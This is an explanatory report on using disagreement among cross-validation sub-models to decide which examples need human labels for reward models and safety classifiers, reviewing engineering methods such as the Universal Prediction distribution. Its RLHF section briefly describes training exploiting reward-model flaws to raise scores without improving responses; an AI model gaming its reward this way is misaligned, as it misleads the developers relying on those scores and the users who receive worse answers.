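# Cross-validation disagreement as a guide to where a reward model needs human labels

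## What are reward models and safety classifiers, and why are human labels scarce?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's output by estimating how good people would judge it to be. Developers train it on human judgements, then use its scores to train language models, such as the ones behind chatbots. A safety classifier scores text for harm and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Both depend on labels, the judgements that people attach to examples, and good labels cost enough that developers have to choose which examples people will look at. Cross-validation, a statistical technique that checks a model by refitting it on parts of its data, may help with that choice.

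### From comparisons to scores

People compare two answers more easily and reliably than they score one answer out of ten, so the standard label for a reward model is a comparison, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from a public dataset called PRISM. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer. According to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on training models with human feedback, annotators often record how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of five or eight points, but almost everyone reduces this to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

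A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these choices to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

p(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person picks the Ramaphosa answer is sigmoid(1), or about 73%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded choice. Here it is 0.31 if the person chose the Ramaphosa answer and 1.31 if they chose the Zuma answer, and the less expected choice would also change the two scores more. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score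 would not change any prediction, and a score of 1.5 has no meaning on its own.

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model already trained on a large body of text. They replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. In the simplest version, developers train only the new layer. The rest of the network converts the prompt and response into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B, an older open model), and the score is a weighted sum of that list. Liu and colleagues show that finding the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' lists. This takes so little compute that a developer can refit the layer many times, which wouldn't be practical if each refit meant training the whole network.

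Once trained, the reward model stands in for people. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

average reward − τ × KL(trained model, starting model),

where the KL divergence measures how far the language model's responses have drifted from those of the version it started as, and τ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model has flaws, and the optimisation can raise the score by exploiting them without making the responses any better. A reward model that is right on average can therefore still do damage. If it overrates confident medical advice, say, because it saw few comparisons on medicine, training will push the language model towards confident medical advice. Some newer methods, notably Direct Preference Optimization,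 skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the comparisons directly. They need the comparisons just as much.

### Safety classifiers and their thresholds

To train a safety classifier, people usually label one text at a time as harmful or harmless. The classifier learns to output a score, often between 0 and 1, and the developer picks the threshold above which the system blocks a message or sends it to a human reviewer.

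Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages are harmful. With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier might flag 12 of the harmful messages and 5 harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.5, it might flag 18 of the harmful messages and 60 harmless ones. Changing the threshold doesn't correct a wrong score, though. If the classifier gives a harmful request a score of 0.1 because the request is in a dialect missing from the training data, both thresholds let it through. An error that moves a score from 0.95 to 0.99 has no effect at either threshold. A developer with only a few hundred labels would want to use them on errors that lead the system to make the wrong decision.

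### What a human label costs

Most labelling contracts are private, so prices are hard to determine. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the survey above, Lambert estimates that one piece of human preference data in 2026 costs $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to choose between two long responses to a deliberately difficult query. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which gathered preferences from 3,603 people in five countries, the vendor set hourly rates between $28 and $90 according to education and country. At those rates, seven minutes costs between about $3.30 and $10.50. One opinion is often not enough. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large open dataset, required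 three to five independent annotators per comparison, with a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. With that many annotators, a hard comparison could cost anywhere from $10 to $50, though this estimate combines figures from three projects, none of which reported such a price.

Simple labels are much cheaper. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), on hate speech in TikTok comments, reports that human labels cost about 8 cents each, or $416 for 5,000 comments. This price is probably a better guide to routine safety-classifier labels than to difficult ones, where the annotator may have to know whether a chemistry answer would help someone make a poison.

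The price per label also doesn't reflect the difficulty of buying labels. According to Lambert, a smaller contract costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and buyers often discard much of the early batches while they and the vendor are still settling the instructions. Comparisons are also most useful when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so each new model needs new comparisons.

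### How much of the labelling models now do

Language models already do much of this work. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that AI feedback became the default after some early debate over whether it worked. Price is an obvious reason, since an AI label typically costs less than a cent. In the TikTok project, GPT-5.2 labelled comments for a tenth of a cent each. The saving is smaller with the most expensive models. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates about $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, against £0.41 for three crowdworkers, while a model on the researchers' own hardware would cost a quarter of a cent at most. Even research on how to choose comparisons often uses no human labellers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used a large language model as the judge to make large controlled experiments affordable, but says it does not aim to replace human judgement altogether.

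Substituting model labels for human ones seems reasonable on ordinary material. *TaP* (2025) checked 300 randomly chosen samples and found that human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time. Agreement between people and models was similar, reaching 90% in one pairing. Despite academic results like these, the leading laboratories still buy human comparisons, which Lambert says they regard as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside those companies knows the proportions of human and model labels behind the latest systems. Lambert also passes on the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias that the judge repeats in every label.

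Model judges also cannot yet replace people on some subjects. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Most other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance. The gap may not last, because with so few pairs each model's figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. But some of the errors were systematic. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question posed, even when given the instructions that told human judges not to focus on this.

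The experts' work in that experiment shows why such labels are scarce. Baig and colleagues assigned four researchers to each of 45 prompts. For every five prompts, each researcher spent 90 minutes scoring proposals alone and 60 minutes discussing them with a partner. This took about 90 researcher-hours for a benchmark of 92 comparisons. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Discussion, together with a filter for strong confidence, raised agreement to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a clear gap in scores raised it to the final 77%.

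Some recent work covered in Lambert's survey of the field has a model label most examples and sends a set of difficult ones to humans. This requires deciding which examples are difficult before anyone has labelled them.

### Cross-validation and the choice of the next label

Cross-validation is ordinarily used to estimate how often a model will be wrong on new data. Testing a reward model on the comparisons it was trained on underestimates the error rate, because training has already adjusted the model's scores to fit those comparisons. In K-fold cross-validation, the developer shuffles the labelled data and divides them into K equal parts, called folds. With 10,000 comparisons and K = 5, each fold holds 2,000. The developer trains a model on four of the folds, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has been used once as the test. If the five models pick the wrong response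 in 29%, 27%, 31%, 28% and 30% of their test comparisons, the estimated error is the average, 29%. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold is a single comparison, so the developer trains 10,000 models, each on 9,999 comparisons, and tests each model on the one left out.

Afterwards the developer normally discards the sub-models, keeping only their average error, and fits a master model to all 10,000 comparisons. An average error of 29% could combine 10% on cooking questions with 45% on drug interactions. The developer can break the errors down by topic, but only for topics that already have labels. The average also doesn't show how accurate the model will be on a prompt unlike any in the dataset.

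Engineers face a similar shortage when they design cars or aircraft. A detailed crash simulation may take many hours to run, so an engineer might simulate about fifty designs and fit a surrogate model, a fast approximation that predicts the results for the rest. The engineer should next simulate a design where the surrogate is least reliable. Reward modelling poses much the same problem, with a person's judgement in place of the simulation and the reward model in place of the surrogate.

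This report uses "active selection" to mean choosing what to label by an acquisition score instead of at random. Machine-learning researchers call the general approach active learning. There are different ways to score how useful a label would be. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, look at the range of plausible values for the difference in reward between two responses. If the whole range lies above zero, the first response is almost certainly better, and a label would add little even if the range is wide. If a narrower range includes zero, the better response is still in doubt, so they prefer to label that pair. The evidence is mixed on whether active selection beats random choice in practice.

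Many acquisition scores come from an ensemble, a group of models trained to predict the same quantity. For example, five reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points might score one response between 1.9 and 2.2, and another between −1 and 3. The models disagree more about the second response, so labeling it looks like the better use of an annotator's time.

A new label may not help where a reward model is uncertain, because uncertainty has two sources. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would reduce. For example, a reward model trained on no comparisons about Portuguese tax law could improve a lot with a few. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data the developer collects. The researchers in *TASTE* disagreed partly because some people misread a proposal, which a conversation could correct, and partly because they weighted importance,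 novelty and tractability differently. When different weightings divide researchers over a pair of proposals, the correct prediction may be 50%, and a hundred more labels would only confirm it. A reward model can also output the same 50% because it has had no training data on the subject, and only then is a label worth collecting.

The sub-models from cross-validation are an ensemble too, and the developer has already trained them. Each was trained with a different fold of the data left out. The more their predictions for an unlabelled example differ, the more the prediction depends on which comparisons were in the training set, and the more a new label nearby could help settle it. Engineers already choose simulation runs in a similar way, using what Ben Salem and co-authors named the Universal Prediction distribution. The proposal is to choose comparisons for human labelling this way too,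 by keeping the sub-models, running them over the unlabelled comparisons, and sending people the ones on which the sub-models disagree most. There appears to be no published test of the engineering method on a language reward model, so the case for it rests on how the method performs in engineering and on the results of using other ensembles to choose what to label.

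## How did engineers turn cross-validation into an estimate of local uncertainty?

Spreading simulation runs evenly over the possible inputs requires no knowledge of the results, but it uses as many runs where the output barely changes as where it changes fast. In *Adaptive surrogate modeling for high-dimensional spatio-temporal output*, Kapusuzoglu, Matsumoto and colleagues (2022) instead used the results so far to find regions where their surrogate for a gas turbine blade was inaccurate. Engineers can't know the surrogate's error at an input before running the simulation there, so they have to estimate it from the runs already done.

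### Kriging and its variance

Kriging, a family of surrogates named after the South African mining engineer D.G. Krige, provides an estimate of local uncertainty automatically. Machine-learning researchers call it Gaussian-process regression. It predicts the output at a new input as a weighted combination of the outputs already observed. Each prediction comes with a variance, which is zero at the inputs the engineer has already simulated (the design points) and generally grows with distance from them.

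The formula for kriging variance uses the positions of the design points but not their outputs. The outputs affect the variance only indirectly, through fitted settings such as how quickly the correlation between two outputs falls with distance. With the same settings and design points, a flat function and a jagged one would get the same variance. Kriging variance is therefore a better guide to where data are missing than to where the function is hard to predict.

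Many other surrogates, including polynomial regression, support vector machines and ordinary neural networks, give a prediction without a variance. No type of surrogate is best on every problem, so an engineer who insisted on a variance might have to accept worse predictions.

### Earlier methods and their clustered samples

Cross-validation gave engineers a way round this, because they can refit any surrogate with some of its data missing. Kleijnen and van Beers (2003), in *Application-driven Sequential Designs for Simulation Experiments*, began with a few evenly spaced runs and listed candidate inputs between them. They deleted one run at a time, refitted the surrogate, and recorded its prediction at every candidate. From these predictions they calculated a jackknife variance, a standard statistical estimate of uncertainty that comes from leaving out observations. If they deleted m runs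 in turn, the "pseudo-value" for run i was

m × (prediction with all runs) − (m − 1) × (prediction without run i),

and the jackknife variance was the estimated variance of the average pseudo-value. The first term is the same for every i, and a little algebra reduces the whole expression to m − 1 times the spread. Since m is the same for all candidates, the one with the highest jackknife variance is simply the one on which the sub-models disagree most.

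Kleijnen and van Beers tried this on two functions. One was x/(1 − x), which describes waiting time in a queue and rises steeply as the traffic x approaches the queue's capacity. Their method put most of its runs in the steep part. With 19 runs, its mean squared error was about a seventh of the average for Latin hypercube designs, which divide the range into equal intervals and sample once at random in each. With 24 runs on a polynomial with several peaks, it was about a twentieth. The gains were large, but each function had only one input. The comparison may also have favoured the new method because it always included both ends of the range. Latin hypercube designs usually miss the ends, and kriging predicts badly beyond its outermost data.

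Other engineers used the sub-models' errors on the left-out runs instead of their disagreement. These errors exist only at design points, but the next simulation has to be run somewhere else. *Adaptive surrogate models for parametric studies* (Fuhg, 2019) describes several ways to extend them to other inputs. Li and co-authors gave each error an influence on the surrounding inputs that decayed exponentially with distance. Aute and co-authors fitted a second surrogate to the errors and simulated the input with the largest predicted error among those far enough from existing design points. They called this the space-filling cross-validation trade-off. *A Robust Error-Pursuing Sequential Sampling Approach for Global Metamodeling* (Xu and co-authors, 2014) introduced CV-Voronoi, which divides the inputs into Voronoi cells, each containing everything closer to one design point than to any other.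 The engineer finds the cell whose design point has the largest error and simulates the input in that cell farthest from the design point.

The distance rules in these methods counter the tendency of cross-validation sampling to cluster new points around old ones. A large error at a design point leads the method to place the next run nearby. Disagreement between sub-models can have the same effect, because a sub-model may predict wildly near the run left out of its fit, which raises the spread where the engineer already knows the answer. To prevent this, Jin and co-authors multiplied the sub-models' deviation from the master model by the distance to the design points. Clustering wastes runs because a deterministic simulation returns nearly the same output for nearly the same input. It can also make kriging numerically unstable because, as Fuhg explains, two design points very close together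 produce almost identical columns in a matrix that the computer has to invert.

### The Universal Prediction distribution

In *Universal Prediction Distribution for Surrogate Models*, Ben Salem, Roustant and colleagues (2015) addressed the cause of this clustering by giving each sub-model less influence near the run omitted from its training data. With n runs, leave-one-out cross-validation produces n sub-models, and so n predictions at any input x. The Universal Prediction (UP) distribution treats these predictions as possible outputs at x and weights each one. It assumes that the sub-models' errors resemble the master model's.

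The simplest weights would ignore the sub-model that lacks the design point nearest to x and count the other n − 1 equally. The uncertainty estimate would then jump wherever the nearest design point changed. Ben Salem and colleagues therefore use a smooth version. If d(x, x_i) is the distance from x to design point x_i, the weight of the sub-model fitted without x_i is

w_i(x) = [1 − exp(−d(x, x_i)² / ρ²)] / Σ_j [1 − exp(−d(x, x_j)² / ρ²)].

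The numerator is 0 at x_i, 0.63 at distance ρ and 0.98 at distance 2ρ, where ρ is the largest distance from any design point to its nearest neighbour. The denominator makes the weights add up to 1. Each sub-model therefore gets no weight at the point left out of its training, little weight close to that point, and about as much weight as the others far away.

Writing s_i(x) for the prediction of the sub-model without run i, the UP mean and UP variance are

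m(x) = Σ_i w_i(x) s_i(x)

σ²(x) = Σ_i w_i(x) [s_i(x) − m(x)]².

The UP variance is the spread of the sub-models' predictions, weighted unequally. An interpolating surrogate exactly reproduces the output of every run used to fit it. At design point x_i, every sub-model fitted to that run therefore predicts the same known output, and the one fitted without it has zero weight. The UP variance there is exactly zero, so it gives the engineer no reason to repeat a run. A reward model usually doesn't reproduce every human choice it was trained on, so its UP variance would not be guaranteed to be zero at its training points.

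### A worked example

Suppose an engineer has run a simulation at x = 0, 1 and 3 and obtained outputs of 1, 3 and 1. The surrogate joins neighbouring points with straight lines and, if necessary, continues the end lines outwards. Removing one run leaves two points, so each sub-model is a single straight line:

- without the run at 0, the prediction is 4 − x;
- without the run at 1, it is 1 everywhere;
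- without the run at 3, it is 1 + 2x.

The nearest-neighbour distances are 1, 1 and 2, so ρ = 2.

At x = 2, the three sub-models predict 2, 1 and 5. The distances to the missing runs are 2, 1 and 1, so the tops of the weight fractions are 1 − exp(−1) = 0.632, 1 − exp(−0.25) = 0.221, and 0.221 again. Dividing by their total, 1.074, gives weights of 0.588, 0.206 and 0.206. The UP mean is 0.588 × 2 + 0.206 × 1 + 0.206 × 5 = 2.41. The UP variance is 0.588 × (2 − 2.41)² + 0.206 × (1 − 2.41)² + 0.206 × (5 − 2.41)² = 1.89. The same calculation at other inputs gives the following:

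| x | Sub-model predictions | Spread (equal weights) | UP variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (already run) | 4, 1, 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.5, 1, 2 | 1.06 | 0.21 |
| 1 (already run) | 3, 1, 3 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 5 | 2.89 | 1.89 |
| 3 (already run) | 1, 1, 7 | 8.00 | 0 |

With equal weights, the largest disagreement is at x = 3, where the engineer already knows the output. The sub-model fitted without that run extends its line up to 7, far above the true value of 1. An engineer who followed the unweighted spread would simulate at x = 3 again, or right next to it. The UP variance is zero at x = 3 and peaks close to x = 2, in the middle of the widest gap.

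### Choosing the next simulation

Ben Salem and colleagues turn the UP variance into an acquisition score called UP-SMART:

γ(x) = σ²(x) + δ × (distance from x to the nearest design point).

The engineer simulates the input with the highest γ, adds the result to the data, refits all the models and repeats. The constant δ sets how much distance counts, and its suggested value is a small percentage of the variation in the output. In the example, the outputs range from 1 to 3, and one per cent of that range is 0.02. With this δ, the distance term hardly affects the score, which is 1.89 + 0.02 × 1 = 1.91 at x = 2 and 0.22 at x = 0.5.

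The distance term, δ, matters when the sub-models agree by accident. Suppose the outputs at x = 0, 1 and 3 had been 1, 2 and 4. All three points lie on the line 1 + x, and removing any one of them leaves the same line. The UP variance is therefore zero everywhere, even though the real function could have a tall peak between 1 and 3. Without δ, the engineer would have no reason to prefer any input over another. With it, the highest score is at x = 2, the point farthest from any run. The term protects against errors that all the sub-models share, but only by sending the engineer to unexplored inputs, because it contains no information about whether the surrogate is wrong there.

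With its settings held fixed, kriging variance would be the same for outputs of 1, 3 and 1 as for outputs of 1, 2 and 4. The UP variance differs between the two cases because it depends on how much the predictions change when a run is left out.

### Searching for the best output

Engineers often don't need an accurate surrogate everywhere. They may only want the design with the least drag, or the lowest cost. A popular method for this, Efficient Global Optimization (EGO), uses kriging to calculate the expected improvement at each input, which is the average amount by which the output there would beat the best one so far, counting a worse output as zero. Ben Salem and colleagues replace kriging's probability distribution with the UP distribution and call the result UP-EGO. If y* is the lowest output so far, the score is

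Σ_i w_i(x) max(y* − s_i(x), 0) + δ × (distance from x to the nearest design point).

For an engineer who wants the highest output, the improvement is s_i(x) − y*, where y* is now the highest output so far. In the worked example, y* is 3. At x = 2, only the prediction of 5 exceeds it, by 2, and that sub-model has a weight of 0.206, so the expected improvement is 0.41. At x = 0.5, only the prediction of 3.5 exceeds it, and the expected improvement is 0.03. The score peaks near x = 1.7, a little closer to the known high point than the peak of the UP variance. No sub-model predicts an output below 1 between x = 0 and x = 3, so if the engineer wanted the lowest output, the expected improvement would be zero throughout that range and distance alone would determine the next run.

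Ben Salem and colleagues prove that UP-EGO eventually runs simulations arbitrarily close to the true minimum. The theorem requires a closed and bounded input space. The surrogate must interpolate its data, and its predictions must stay within fixed bounds however many runs the engineer adds. It must also give nearby inputs nearby predictions, and its steepness must stay limited as data accumulate. Human judgements that change abruptly between similar responses would make this last condition harder to meet.

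The proof relies on the fact that an endless series of points in a bounded space must include new points very close to old ones. The score must be small near an old point. The distance term is small there, and the sub-model fitted without that point has almost no weight. Its prediction is bounded, so a huge predicted improvement can't offset the low weight. The other sub-models all reproduce the old output, which is no better than the best so far, and because they are continuous, they can't predict anything much better a short distance away. But UP-EGO chose the new point because it had the highest score anywhere, so the score must be small everywhere, including at the true minimum. The score at the minimum is at least δ times its distance to the nearest run, so that distance must shrink towards zero as the highest score does.

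The last step works for any input, not only the minimum, so the runs eventually fill the entire space, as they would if the engineer kept adding points to an evenly spread design. This guarantee comes from the distance term, and the theorem doesn't show that cross-validation finds the minimum any sooner. The theorem also assumes a fixed ρ, whereas the recommended ρ changes as the engineer adds runs. In their software, Ben Salem and colleagues scaled each input to between −1 and 1 and set δ to 0.005% of the output's variation, so distance had only a slight effect in practice. Whether the method is worth using when the number of runs is limited depends on the tests.

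### Tests on functions and a mixing tank

Ben Salem and colleagues tested UP-SMART on four standard mathematical functions. A computer can evaluate these instantly, so they could check each surrogate against hundreds or thousands of true values. They compared three strategies. The first fitted a kriging surrogate and ran simulations where the kriging variance was highest. The second used kriging but chose runs by UP-SMART. The third used UP-SMART with an aggregated surrogate, which combines several types of model according to their cross-validation errors.

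The three strategies performed about equally well on the one-input Viana function and the two-input Branin and six-hump camel functions. On the six-input Hartmann function, the researchers added 150 runs to an initial 60, and UP-SMART with kriging produced a more accurate surrogate than kriging variance did. Their explanation is that kriging variance tends to be high at the edges of the input space, and a space with more inputs has more edge, so the kriging-variance strategy wastes many runs there.

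This evidence is encouraging but thin. Only one of the four functions has more than two inputs, and the paper describes a single starting design for each function, so luck in the initial points could have affected the result. The comparison also leaves out evenly spread designs and the earlier cross-validation methods. The tests support using the UP variance in place of kriging variance, especially for surrogates that have no variance of their own, but they don't establish that it works better than spreading the runs out, the engineering counterpart of labelling comparisons at random.

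The optimisation tests were more thorough, with 20 starting designs for each of four functions. UP-EGO found lower values on average than ordinary EGO on the Branin and camel functions, and it explored all three of Branin's equally good minima. UP-EGO with the aggregated surrogate gave the best results on the Ackley and Hartmann functions. On Hartmann, UP-EGO's results still depended on the starting design after 40 added runs.

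The practical case was a tank that mixes hot and cold fluid. The engineers wanted to predict how unevenly the temperature was distributed at the outlet from the speeds at which the two fluids entered. They began with nine simulations, added ten, and checked the surrogates on 80 more. With UP-SMART and the aggregated surrogate, the relative error fell from 0.16 to 0.10. With kriging and a kriging-based choice of runs, it stayed at 0.16. But the two arms differ in both the surrogate and the way of choosing runs, so the improvement may be due to the aggregated surrogate itself, as Ben Salem and colleagues acknowledge. Testing the aggregated surrogate with ten evenly spread points would have helped to settle this.

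Ben Salem and colleagues published the final version in the *SIAM/ASA Journal on Uncertainty Quantification* in 2017. They say the main drawback is that the UP distribution consists of a finite number of separate predictions, so it can give zero probability to a plausible output that falls between two of them. This causes the most trouble for versions of the method that look for a threshold, which are relevant to safety classifiers.

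### More inputs, batches and folds

Reward models have far more inputs than a mixing tank. The UP weights use a distance that treats all inputs alike, so inputs that don't affect the output can make two similar cases look far apart. To address this, Ben Salem (2018), in *Split, doubt and design in high dimension with general surrogates*, proposed an algorithm that first identifies the inputs that matter. It chooses promising values for those, then uses the remaining inputs to test whether it wrongly excluded any. He tested it on a function with 20 inputs, only six of which mattered, using UP-EGO to choose the values and comparing the result with ordinary EGO and other variants over ten starting designs. He reports that the algorithm was especially efficient with the UP distribution. The test function still had far fewer inputs than the 4,096 numbers that LLaMA 7B produces for each response.

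Much of the later engineering work returned to the sub-models' errors and focused on choosing several runs at once. In *Cross-validation based adaptive sampling for Gaussian process models* (2020), Mohammadi and colleagues estimate the expected squared leave-one-out error between design points. They build a batch one point at a time, with a repulsion function that lowers the score around each point already chosen. *Cross-Validation Based Adaptive Sampling for Multi-Level Gaussian Process Models* (2023) extends this to simulators that can run at several levels of accuracy. In *An Efficient Batch K-Fold Cross-Validation Voronoi Adaptive Sampling Technique* (2020), Wang, Pant and Kaminsky adapt CV-Voronoi for batches and replace leave-one-out with K folds, which requires fewer refits.

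*A novel adaptive sampling approach with batch selection* (Yang, Ruiz López and colleagues, 2026) introduces CV-BASHES (Cross-Validation Batch Adaptive Sampling for High-Efficiency Surrogates), a batch method built on Aute's space-filling trade-off. The method uses K-fold cross-validation to calculate an error for every existing run, then fits a kriging model to predict the error elsewhere. It adds the inputs with the highest predicted errors, subject to three rules. Without such rules, a batch of ten could easily consist of nearly identical simulations, all chosen for the same large error. Each new point must be at least a minimum distance from every other point, old or new, and must also differ from each of them by a minimum amount in every input. The third rule allows only one point per batch from each Voronoi cell.

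On two mathematical functions, Yang and colleagues found that five folds gave almost the same accuracy as leave-one-out with far less computing. Batches of two points worked better on the simpler function and batches of ten on the more irregular one. Using errors to choose points helped only modestly. On the irregular function, CV-BASHES only slightly outperformed MaxPro, which spreads points out without using the simulation's results. Yang and colleagues expect a bigger advantage with a better initial surrogate. Their averages come from three runs of each method, so a small difference could be due to chance.

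Yang and colleagues also used CV-BASHES to predict how far a wall would move during a deep excavation in London Clay. They started with 20 simulated excavations and added ten at a time until they had 90. A neural network trained on these explained 99.6% of the variation in 100 test cases. The simulations took about 30 hours, training the network took 8, and choosing the new simulations took 1.5, so even a fairly elaborate selection method can take little time compared with the simulations themselves. But they didn't try another selection method on this problem, so their results don't show how many simulations CV-BASHES saved.

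CV-BASHES ranks candidates by predicted error, so it needs a second model to predict errors on unknown cases from errors on known ones. The UP variance needs only the sub-models' predictions at the candidate and the candidate's distances to the design points. Engineers can also calculate it without refitting the surrogate once for every run. De Lozzo (2021), in *Source code for gemseo_mlearning.adaptive.distributions.regressor_distribution*, extended the weights to K-fold cross-validation, with five folds by default, in open-source software from the French institute IRT Saint Exupéry. The software also offers the bootstrap, which refits the model on random resamples of the data, 100 times by default. It calculates the UP mean, variance and expected improvement with either method.

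With K folds, each sub-model misses many runs instead of one. The software calculates 1 − exp(−d²/ρ²) for every run in the missing fold, multiplies the results, and scales the weights to add up to 1. A sub-model therefore loses influence near any run it did not see. This is reasonable for a few dozen simulations, but it could go wrong with thousands of comparisons. In the earlier example of 10,000 comparisons and five folds, each weight would be the product of 2,000 factors. Suppose only 100 comparisons in each fold are close enough to matter, and each contributes a factor of 0.90 in one fold and 0.88 in another. Then 0.90¹⁰⁰ is more than nine times 0.88¹⁰⁰. Small chance differences between the folds could give one sub-model nearly all the weight, and the UP variance would then be close to zero however much the other four disagreed.

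## What does the spread of sub-model predictions measure?

The UP variance helps an engineer only if the sub-models tend to disagree where the master model is wrong. Ben Salem and colleagues assumed that they do. Machine-learning researchers had already studied the connection between disagreement and error in neural networks in the early 1990s, and statisticians had a formula for estimating error from disagreement. Two neural networks can disagree even after learning from exactly the same data, a complication that kriging mostly avoids.

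### Query by committee

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training a group of models on the same examples, then asking for the label of an example on which the models split evenly. The paper illustrates the idea with a game in which one player picks a secret number between 0 and 1, and the other names numbers and hears whether each is too high or too low. Each answer narrows the range that could contain the secret number. The committee is a set of guesses drawn at random from the remaining range. Naming a number with half the guesses above it and half below cuts that range roughly in half.

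With a very large committee, each answer provides one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can provide. After ten committee questions, the range is about a thousandth of its original length. After ten numbers named at random, it is still a sixth on average, because most of them fall outside the range, where the answers are already known. Seung and colleagues found the same contrast for the perceptron, a simple linear classifier. Its error fell exponentially with the number of committee queries, but only in inverse proportion to the number of examples when the inputs were random. At first, a two-member committee did hardly better than random inputs. Finding the next query also became slower as the models improved, because there were fewer random inputs the committee disagreed on.

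These results assume that every label is correct and that some setting of the model's weights gives the right answer for every input. Human comparisons don't satisfy either assumption. Also, unlike the sub-models of cross-validation, the committee's members were all trained on the same examples. They disagree because many different weight settings fit those examples equally well.

### Disagreement and error

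A reward model outputs numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. For numerical predictions, Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation between disagreement and error. Let s_1, ..., s_K be the members' predictions for one input, s̄ their average and f the correct value. Each member's error has two parts:

s_k − f = (s_k − s̄) + (s̄ − f).

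Now square both sides and average over the members. The product of the two parts disappears, because the deviations s_k − s̄ add up to zero. What remains is

average of (s_k − f)² = spread + (s̄ − f)²,

or, rearranged,

ensemble's squared error = average member's squared error − spread.

The relation also holds for unequal weights that add up to 1, as long as every average uses the same weights. It therefore covers the UP variance.

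Suppose three sub-models predict that response A's reward exceeds response B's by 0, 1 and 2. Their average prediction is 1, and their spread, measured as variance, is 0.67. If the correct difference is 1.5, the sub-models' squared errors average 0.92, and the squared error of their average prediction is 0.92 − 0.67 = 0.25. If the correct difference is 4, these errors are 9.67 and 9. The spread is 0.67 in both cases because it depends only on the predictions.

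A squared error can't be negative, so the members' average squared error is always at least as large as the spread. When the members disagree strongly, some of them must be badly wrong, although their average may still be right. Weak disagreement doesn't guarantee that they are accurate, since they can all make the same mistake, as Krogh and Vedelsby warned. The master model isn't a member of the ensemble, so the relation doesn't give its error exactly, but its predictions are usually close to the sub-models' average because its training data overlap heavily with theirs.

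Nobody can observe the correct reward difference, only whether a person chose A or B. The algebra still holds if the predictions are probabilities of choosing A and f is 1 for A and 0 for B, but the error then includes the unpredictability of the person's choice.

Krogh and Vedelsby were also early users of the cross-validation ensemble. They wanted their networks to disagree, because for a given average member error, more disagreement means a more accurate ensemble. Training each network on different data was one way to increase disagreement, and they could use the held-out examples to estimate each network's error. They trained five networks on 200 examples of a square wave, a function that jumps between two values, holding out a different 40 examples from each network. The held-out errors and the disagreement on unlabelled inputs together gave a good estimate of the ensemble's true error.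 The ensemble was about as accurate as one whose networks had all been trained on the full 200 examples, but this result varied greatly with the details of the experiment.

In a test of active selection, five networks started with one labelled example, and each example added was whichever of 800 random inputs they disagreed on most. Over 40 runs, the error was clearly lower than with random examples, and the results varied less from run to run. This directly supports labelling where models disagree, though the test used a noiseless function of one input. The paper doesn't mention holding out examples in this test, so the disagreement may have come entirely from the networks' random starting weights.

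Networks that closely fit the same examples must agree at those examples, so Krogh and Vedelsby could argue that a point of strong disagreement can't lie right beside one. Cross-validation sub-models can disagree even at a training example, because each is trained without some of the examples. This is why Ben Salem and colleagues needed their distance-based weights.

### From spread to jackknife variance

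Statisticians usually want to know how much the master model's prediction would have varied if the developer had happened to collect a different set of comparisons of the same size. The spread understates this, because any two sub-models share most of their data. With ten folds, each sub-model trains on nine, and any two have eight in common. The delete-one-fold jackknife corrects for the overlap:

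jackknife variance = (K − 1)/K × Σ_k (s_k − s̄)² = (K − 1) × spread.

Kleijnen and van Beers used the leave-one-out version. The factor is easiest to understand for a model that predicts the average of n numbers. If the average of one fold is 1 above the overall average, removing that fold lowers the prediction by 1/(K − 1). The sub-models' spread is therefore the variance of the fold averages divided by (K − 1)². But each fold average comes from only n/K numbers, so the variance of the fold averages is typically K − 1 times the variance of the overall average. The spread is then 1/(K − 1) of the variance of the overall average, which is the variance the statistician wants.

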